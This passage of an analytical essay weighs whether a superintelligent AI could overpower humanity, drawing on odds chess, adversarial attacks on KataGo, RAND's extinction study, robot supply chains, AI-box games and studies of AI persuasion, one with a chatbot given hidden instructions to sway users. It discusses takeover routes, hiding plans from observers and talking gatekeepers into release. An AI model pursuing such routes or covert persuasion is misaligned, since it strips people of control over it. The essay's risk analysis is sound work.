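| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | Blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | Classical (90 minutes each) | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

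The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that fast games prove little, because people make careless mistakes when they are short of time. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that few strong players would play long games for small prizes, but accepted that the bots would perform several hundred points worse in them.

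The classical games in the table, played in November 2025, support both of them. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the rook-odds bot's performance there at 2,321, compared with 2,909 in blitz against leading grandmasters. Extra thinking time therefore gained the humans almost 600 points, although Leela still moved at blitz speed. Kaufman estimates that, at the classical pace, rook odds give an even game to a player rated about 2,400 and knight odds to one rated about 2,600, both still very strong players. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

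Skill can therefore make up for a large deficit, but how large depends on the engine's training and the pace of the game. If an AI could force people to make decisions within minutes, it would have something like Leela's advantage in blitz. People who could cut the power first and investigate afterwards would be closer to the players in Jerusalem. Xiong said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds bots had helped him, but humanity might get no practice against a hostile superintelligence.

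The experiments do not show whether humanity's lead in armies, money and electricity is comparable to an advantage of one knight or three queens in chess. titotal thinks that a lead would have to be far larger than 30 per cent to be decisive, since outnumbered generals have often won, but that humanity's lead could be enormous if people caught the AI early.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

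The machines in the odds matches exploited human weaknesses, but people have also found weaknesses in a Go program that was much better than they were. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how a second program, the adversary, was trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

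The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games against an unrepaired KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play much better than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at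 over 99 per cent for most of a lost game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, describes how Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. A single rating scale, such as the one behind the Dota 2 odds, cannot represent this cycle.

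People can also use the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and another of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he also beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

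KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training brought its win rate back to 47 per cent at 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **More training on such positions.** A new ring attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 positions a move. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, gives 27 per cent at 65,536. Another attack beat the May 2024 version 56 per cent of the time at that higher setting.
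- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games to them, but a new one won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions a move, after training with less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The ring attack still worked.

The defences did make attacks harder. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at its lowest search setting, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the method he used is hard for people to learn and needs more precision as KataGo searches more.

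A superintelligence could have similar gaps, and people could exploit them without being cleverer than it, but they would have to find them first. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without finding the ring attack. The researchers found it using another program that could play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly. AI companies could look for weaknesses in their own models in the same way before releasing them. This would be much harder with an AI that had escaped and was still learning, and people could not repeat a war until they found an attack that worked.

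### Why better measurements extend some forecasts so little

The second part of Lee's objection is about complexity. He suspects that organisms, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to understand fully, so even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments to check its predictions. He sees a tension in what Yudkowsky and Soares say about this. They argue that evolution is so unpredictable that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are", but their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how to design new forms of life from DNA.

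Chaotic systems show how a limit of this kind can arise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, at least until they become large. If the error starts at e and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e × 2^(t / T)

Suppose forecasters know a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches about 1,000 kilometres. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring the position to within a metre, a thousand times more precisely, adds only ten more days. Measuring it to within a millimetre, a million times more precisely than at first, extends the forecast to about 30 days. These numbers are invented, but in any system where errors double at a steady rate, a thousandfold improvement in precision adds about ten doubling times.

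In such a system, even an AI with vastly better instruments and perfect calculations could predict only moderately further ahead than people can. But nobody has measured a doubling time for elections or wars, and they may not be chaotic in this exact sense. Many useful facts about chaotic systems are also easy to predict. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

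### Benthall's argument about self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses limits on prediction to question how quickly an AI could make itself more intelligent. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence I increases, O is the effort going into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If O rises in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that R might rise too, because the system would make the easy improvements first. For example, if O = 2I and R = I + 1, the rate approaches two units a year and never exceeds it, so there is no explosion.

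To find out whether recalcitrance rises, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a predicting system with Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the system has seen data D. The system could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, P(H), but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data. Or it could collect more informative data, which means interacting with the world. Rewriting its own code is therefore not enough, and Benthall recommends that policy focus on access to data and storage.

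Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive. A limit far above the human level does not help humanity much, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic about neurons suggests that the limit on speed is that high. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible in practice for most large problems, which leaves a lot of room for better approximations. Companies can supply the hardware and data that the system cannot create for itself. Benthall also provisionally accepts Bostrom's claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would dominate the world. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but little reason to think that people would defeat a superintelligence that already existed.

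### Plans that depend on experiments

titotal makes a more direct argument about defeat, as part of a wider case against AI doom called the "bullseye framework". On this view, any plan for taking over the world will include steps that nobody can work out by calculation alone. In Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins mixed in a beaker, for instance, titotal doubts that an AI could model the proteins accurately enough to build a working nanofactory without a great deal of trial and error. The plan would then take longer, the AI could make serious mistakes, and people would have more chances to notice.

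The strength of this argument depends on how likely each experiment is to expose the plan. In an invented example where each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the probability of exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, after ten experiments and 92 per cent after fifty. If the AI can reduce the risk to half a per cent per experiment, the probability after fifty is only 22 per cent. So the argument is strong if secrecy is difficult and people are watching, and much weaker if the experiments look like ordinary research.

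Defenders of premise 5 reply that a few extra months would not help much unless somebody was monitoring for such plans. They also doubt that an AI clever enough to want to take over would be unable to see that its attempt would fail. titotal expects early systems to have flaws, especially at tasks they were not designed for, such as world conquest, and thinks a premature rebellion is likely. The Go results give some support to the idea that a brilliant system can still badly misjudge its chances.

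### Steering without a perfect forecast

A more general reply is that an agent can control things it cannot predict. The designers of atomic bombs did not need to calculate where every atom would end up. A plan can also allow for many different outcomes. Cortés presumably did not intend to lose Tenochtitlan in 1520, but he had enough men and allies left to return.

Balancing a broom upright on one's hand is a simple example. Suppose a small tilt doubles every fifth of a second. After two seconds without correction it will be about a thousand times larger, so it is almost impossible to say in advance which way the broom will fall. But if someone moves their hand to correct the tilt every fifth of a second, it at most doubles between corrections. If a machine reacted ten times as fast, the tilt would grow by only about 7 per cent. Its speed makes it much better at balancing the broom, even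 though it may be hardly any better at predicting which way an uncontrolled broom would fall.

This reply answers the claim that an AI would need perfect foresight, but not Lee's point about resources. An AI can correct its mistakes only if it survives them. In a conflict, people would also correct their own mistakes and try to disrupt the AI's plans. Above all, the AI must be able to observe what is happening and act on it, which may mean waiting for human workers.

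## Whether an AI could win in the physical world

Lee argues in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that intelligence helps anyone who wants to control the world, but that they also need manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. A rogue AI would start without any of these, because a newly trained system has no hands, factories or power stations of its own.

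### Lee's argument from physical resources

Lee gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb but could not build one himself. Six years later, President Truman decided how to use the bombs that the government had built. Lee expects an AI that invented a weapon to have the same problem. It would need a lot of help to build the weapon, and its helpers would have no obvious reason to let it keep control afterwards. Lee later used Fermi and Turing to make the same point.

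Lee also imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would know how a gun works but would probably starve, or die in a fight, before he could make one. He would need steel, which requires miners, furnaces and tools that other people had made with other tools. This goes further than Chapman's point about culture, which defenders of premise 5 answer by saying that an AI can absorb everything people have written. Lee's time traveller already has the knowledge and still fails. However, an AI would arrive in a world full of furnaces and machine tools, many of them computer-controlled, and of people who work for money.

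Even a successful attack could be fatal to the AI. If it tricked someone into releasing a virus that killed everybody, nobody would be left to repair data centres, power lines and fibre-optic cables, and the AI would soon stop running. Lee therefore recommends defending the physical world by keeping the computers that run power plants off the internet and keeping people in control of military drones.

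Lee asked a cybersecurity researcher for the most important cases in 15 years in which hackers had disrupted physical infrastructure, and got three. A computer worm slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, an attack in 2015 left about 200,000 Ukrainians without power for a few hours, and another in 2021 closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. He thought that even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat. That would mean about 20 attacks a year, and if the Ukrainian case is typical, each would leave two million people without electricity. Countries could probably live with this if the attacks came one at a time and engineers could restore the power by hand, as they did in Ukraine, but an AI trying to win would have good reason to launch them all at once.

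### From a design to a working machine

An AI that designed a weapon would still have to build it, a step that takeover stories often skip. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Engineers have to obtain unusual materials, build precise equipment, test what they make, and learn from mistakes that aren't described in textbooks. An AI whose first attempt had to succeed would have even more reason to test than a company does.

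Progress in games is a poor guide to whether an AI could win in the physical world. The program AlphaZero overtook human Go players after about a day of playing against itself, but scientists cannot do research that way. A biologist who wants to know what a molecule does to a living cell eventually has to test it on one.

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, describes how much faster thinking would help:

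new time = old time × (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the share of a project that consists of thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a third of a 15-year project is thinking. At MIRI's figure of ten thousand times human speed, the thinking takes almost no time, but the project still lasts ten years. If nine tenths of the work is thinking, the project lasts a year and a half.

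Nobody has measured p for the projects that matter, and it could change. Much of the time spent on the F-35 went to contracts, budgets and pilot safety, none of which would delay an AI working in secret. MIRI's argument that fast thinkers would choose designs that need few experiments implies that they would raise p. The formula gives good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's imagined week, but an AI that took five years could still win if nobody was trying to stop it.

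### People, robots and new technology

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection that an AI would have no body. They argue that an AI with an internet connection could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to act for it, just as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The comparison is a little too favourable to the AI, because a crime boss usually builds the organisation before going to prison. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky compares disembodied AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks everyone would agree that this was worrying. But unlike those humans, who would have their own farms and power stations, the AIs would be running on servers that their enemies maintain.

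A hostile AI might not need humans for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software holds back today's robots more than hardware does, so a clever enough AI could make good use of the ones that exist. It could hack them, or companies might put it in charge of them. The longer it takes for AI to become that clever, the more robots there will be. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

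*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, sets out a dilemma for such an AI. If it builds a large force of robots, people will notice and attack before it finishes. If it does not, it still depends on an electricity grid that people run and could destroy. The dilemma is less severe if companies build the robots themselves, because the build-up then does not look suspicious.

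*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Lee, covers how long the AI would have to wait. Cotra, who wrote the report from which Karnofsky took his figures, uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died. These systems would have to run the power stations, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the robots. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

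Lee's pessimism about robots comes from reporting on them. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. Robot hands are much worse than human ones at jobs that need a delicate sense of touch, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be quicker at working out what the textbooks omit.

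Lee and Cotra disagree partly about how close today's robots are to a good prototype. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 100 million in a little over 13 years. If each robot lasted only a week, it would take about 19 years to have 100 million working at once, so even terrible reliability would add less than six years if the doubling continued. Lee himself expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, but he doesn't think anyone has a good prototype yet. Cotra thinks the machines now on sale may mostly need better software.

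New technology might make humanoid robots unnecessary. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing people in a laboratory to produce tiny machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, though he thinks it could take decades. In his 2023 article, he cited a 2006 scientific review which found that no one could reliably predict whether building things atom by atom was feasible. He added that computer chips, the best nanoscale technology people have, need some of the most expensive factories in the world. Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves without a factory, but not how long it would take to design a useful one.

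### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

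For each of three threats that people commonly regard as existential, the team worked out what an AI would have to do and whether anyone would survive.

Nuclear war appeared the least likely to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everybody or contaminate all the farmland. The RAND report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes, concludes that there is "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons under existing constraints.

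A pandemic was harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out how many people would survive even an extraordinarily deadly disease. With a world population of about 8.2 billion and a death rate of 99.99 per cent,

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this many survivors would be more than enough. But they would be very thinly spread. A city of a million would have about a hundred people left, with no electricity and nobody to deliver food. The team concluded that engineered diseases might come closer to killing everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and did not rule it out.

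Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer thinks that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable reports that RAND called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but admitted that it was unclear what part AI would play.

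The team concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to hunt for survivors after society had collapsed.

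Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Someone could accept all of the study's findings and still disagree with him, because his position depends on a judgement about what is worth risking.

The first item on the list, having extinction as an objective, depends on which threats RAND chose. Nobody could carry out any of the three scenarios by accident, so an AI would have to intend them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat that they expect extinction mainly as a side effect of an AI's use of the Earth's resources. An AI whose industrial expansion left people nowhere to live would not need extinction as an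 objective, and RAND did not examine that scenario.

The last item is more secure, and it gives a cautious AI a reason to wait. An essay from AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk its own destruction, so this would be closer to murder-suicide than to a sensible way of gaining power. An AI that needs to keep running to achieve its goals therefore has a reason not to kill everyone early. That reason would not protect people from a system that did not care whether it survived.

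### Killing everyone and controlling everyone

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that RAND had asked the wrong question, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time.

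The Dutch figure makes conquest look easier than it was. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting before the surrender. The bombing worked because a large German army was already in the country and more bombers could follow, and an AI would also need a threat that people believed. The occupation ended in 1945 after armies from outside fought their way in, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies. Still, a ruler needs to frighten, deceive or disable only enough people to stop the rest from resisting.

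In the comments on LessWrong, one reader complained that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone, and could not see how loss of control would make nuclear weapons any better at doing so. The reply was that whoever rules a population can order some of its members to kill the others, as many governments have done with simple weapons. Another commenter wanted the critics to name a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory had fairly objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should use only three methods, but the rebuttal describes no fourth method of killing. It adds hacking banks to hire helpers and spreading propaganda, which are ways of getting control.

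RAND's four requirements look quite different if the aim is to rule:

| What RAND says an AI needs for extinction | Whether it would need this to rule people |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. Any goal that power would serve is enough |
| Control over weapons or dangerous industry | Some, enough to make threats believable, unless people obey for other reasons |
| Persuasion and concealment | Yes, at least until it can rely on force |
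| The ability to keep running without people | No. People could do the work |

Ruling people would pose difficulties that exterminating them would not. An AI that relied on human workers would have to watch them and keep them obedient, perhaps for decades, and any of them might sabotage it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees, but they disagree about how quickly that number could fall. Cotra thinks that millions of robots and only a few thousand people might eventually be enough. Lee doubts it, because a civilisation needs materials from all over the world, and if a robot gets stuck in a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to free it. But he thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people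 would refuse.

How easily people could stop a takeover depends partly on how many human workers the AI still needs. Tens of millions of workers could bring an AI down by going on strike, but if it needed only a thousand, it could guard them or find a thousand who were willing to work for it. An AI could therefore become able to hold power well before it could do without people. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical work. Like the briber, such an AI would not be prepotent, but it could still stay in power if nobody dared to be the first to stop working for it.

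People who estimate the danger often do not say which of these outcomes they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, reports that some researchers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. RAND's findings are a reason to lower estimates of the risk of extinction, but they have almost no bearing on how likely AI is to take control.

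### The checkpoints argument

If an AI has to wait for factories, robots and weapons, people will have time to change their minds. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and put it in roughly this form:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several checkpoints.
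2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control over the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to switch it off.
3. At every checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore people are able to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in a 2023 Noema essay that extinction from a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They reasoned that a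 superintelligence would know it depended on people for energy and chips, and would protect them as people ought to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. That may be true as long as the dependence lasts, but an AI might eventually replace people, as farmers replaced horses with tractors, and it might control them even while it still needed them.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes planning and persuasion, so they infer that such a system would probably find ways to get resources without human help. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

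This argument moves rather quickly from a definition to the conclusion that the AI would win. Most of the examples concern money, software and influence, and an AI with a billion dollars would still have to pay people to do physical work such as pouring concrete. The examples support the claim that an AI might get by without people's *knowing* help, which is enough to defeat Schmidt's version but not Lee's. The AI's ability to copy itself is a better answer to the off switch, but every copy needs a powerful enough computer that somebody keeps running.

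The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build a superintelligence at all. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree to stop, and the paper doubts that they can do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, researchers understand little of how the models work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

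Another weakness is that the argument shows at most that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. Someone who expects a catastrophe can agree with that, and Yudkowsky does, since he is campaigning for governments to stop the research. The argument is reassuring only if people will use at least one of their chances.

Having several chances to stop a dangerous AI makes success more likely, but how much more depends on whether those chances fail together. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people miss each one 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, people miss all five about 0.24 per cent of the time. But suppose that in a tenth of cases a single cause, such as an AI that hides its intentions or a race between two countries, makes people miss every checkpoint. Even if the overall miss rate for each checkpoint stays at 30 per cent, the chance of missing all five rises to about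 10 per cent, roughly 40 times higher. Competition and poor understanding, the causes that Swoboda and colleagues describe, are also shared across checkpoints.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with people who might have to stop an AI attack already under way. Participants advised the American president during a major cyberattack. About a week later in the game, RAND told them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers for no known reason. The participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis. They had noticed the attack at once but did not know for the first week that an AI was behind it, whereas Schmidt had assumed that people would notice and know which computers to turn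 off.

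## Whether persuasion could replace force

RAND's condition that an AI would have to persuade people to help it may be easier to meet than it sounds. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the most damaging people in history gained control of large parts of the world by convincing others with words, not by being the strongest physically. He expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an internet connection could do the same, and he blames Hollywood and the media for the idea that it would need robots.

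Dictators show that someone can command an army without being able to beat one. But Ord's examples are all people who succeeded. Many people with similar ambitions never found an audience, and those who did usually had a party, a public grievance or a weak government to exploit. Their careers don't show how much of their power came from skill with words, or how much more a better talker would have gained.

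### The AI-box experiments

Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky thought that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and in 2002 he tried to test this by playing the AI against people who were sure they would never let it out. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, each for at least two hours in a private chat. Both let him out, although he had promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in.

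Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse for any reason or none, and could not consult friends. The AI's player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. Neither player could reveal what they had said. This was meant to keep sceptics from insisting that they would have resisted, but it also prevents anyone from finding out what worked.

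The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three further games for money, of which he won one and lost two, bringing his record to three wins in five. His policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and could not imagine giving in, so the five gatekeepers were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

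The stakes were also unrealistic. Releasing a pretend AI harms nobody, and it cost the first two gatekeepers no more than 20 dollars. The gatekeeper who lost one of the later games wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. The games give people who are certain that no words could move them a reason for doubt, but they are almost no help in estimating what a superintelligence could do to a guard who believed the danger was real.

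### AI against debaters and canvassers

Language models have made larger experiments possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to change the rating, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They measured how much further these participants' ratings moved than those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

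The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
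|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

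The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. These canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to nearly nothing. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the fourth experiment. All the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to a stranger, so the results don't show that an AI could be more persuasive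 than a colleague someone has trusted for 20 years.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a service much like ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from three American states and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

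One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month in the intended direction by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion had a just detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

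The subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the site, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The tenfold difference between the two methods therefore comes from a factor of about two because many people received no message and a factor of about five because the message was weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

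Timing also exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest, but many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert message within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was about two-fifths that of the open conversation. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not choose those people at random.

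Members of the covert group were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased or say that it was trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues didn't give the chatbot stronger instructions or train a model specially for persuasion. A determined company could do either, but a chatbot that pushed harder would be easier to detect.

These findings fit Simon's (2026) argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help an election campaign, but it is not enough to take over a country.

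In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. This is good evidence against an enormous effect on public opinion, but weaker evidence about secret attempts to influence a few people, which outsiders might never hear about.

The adviser whose recommendations ministers are afraid to ignore would also have much less trouble getting attention. Velez and colleagues' chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. A finance minister who consulted an AI about the budget every morning would give it a chance to persuade each time.

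### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

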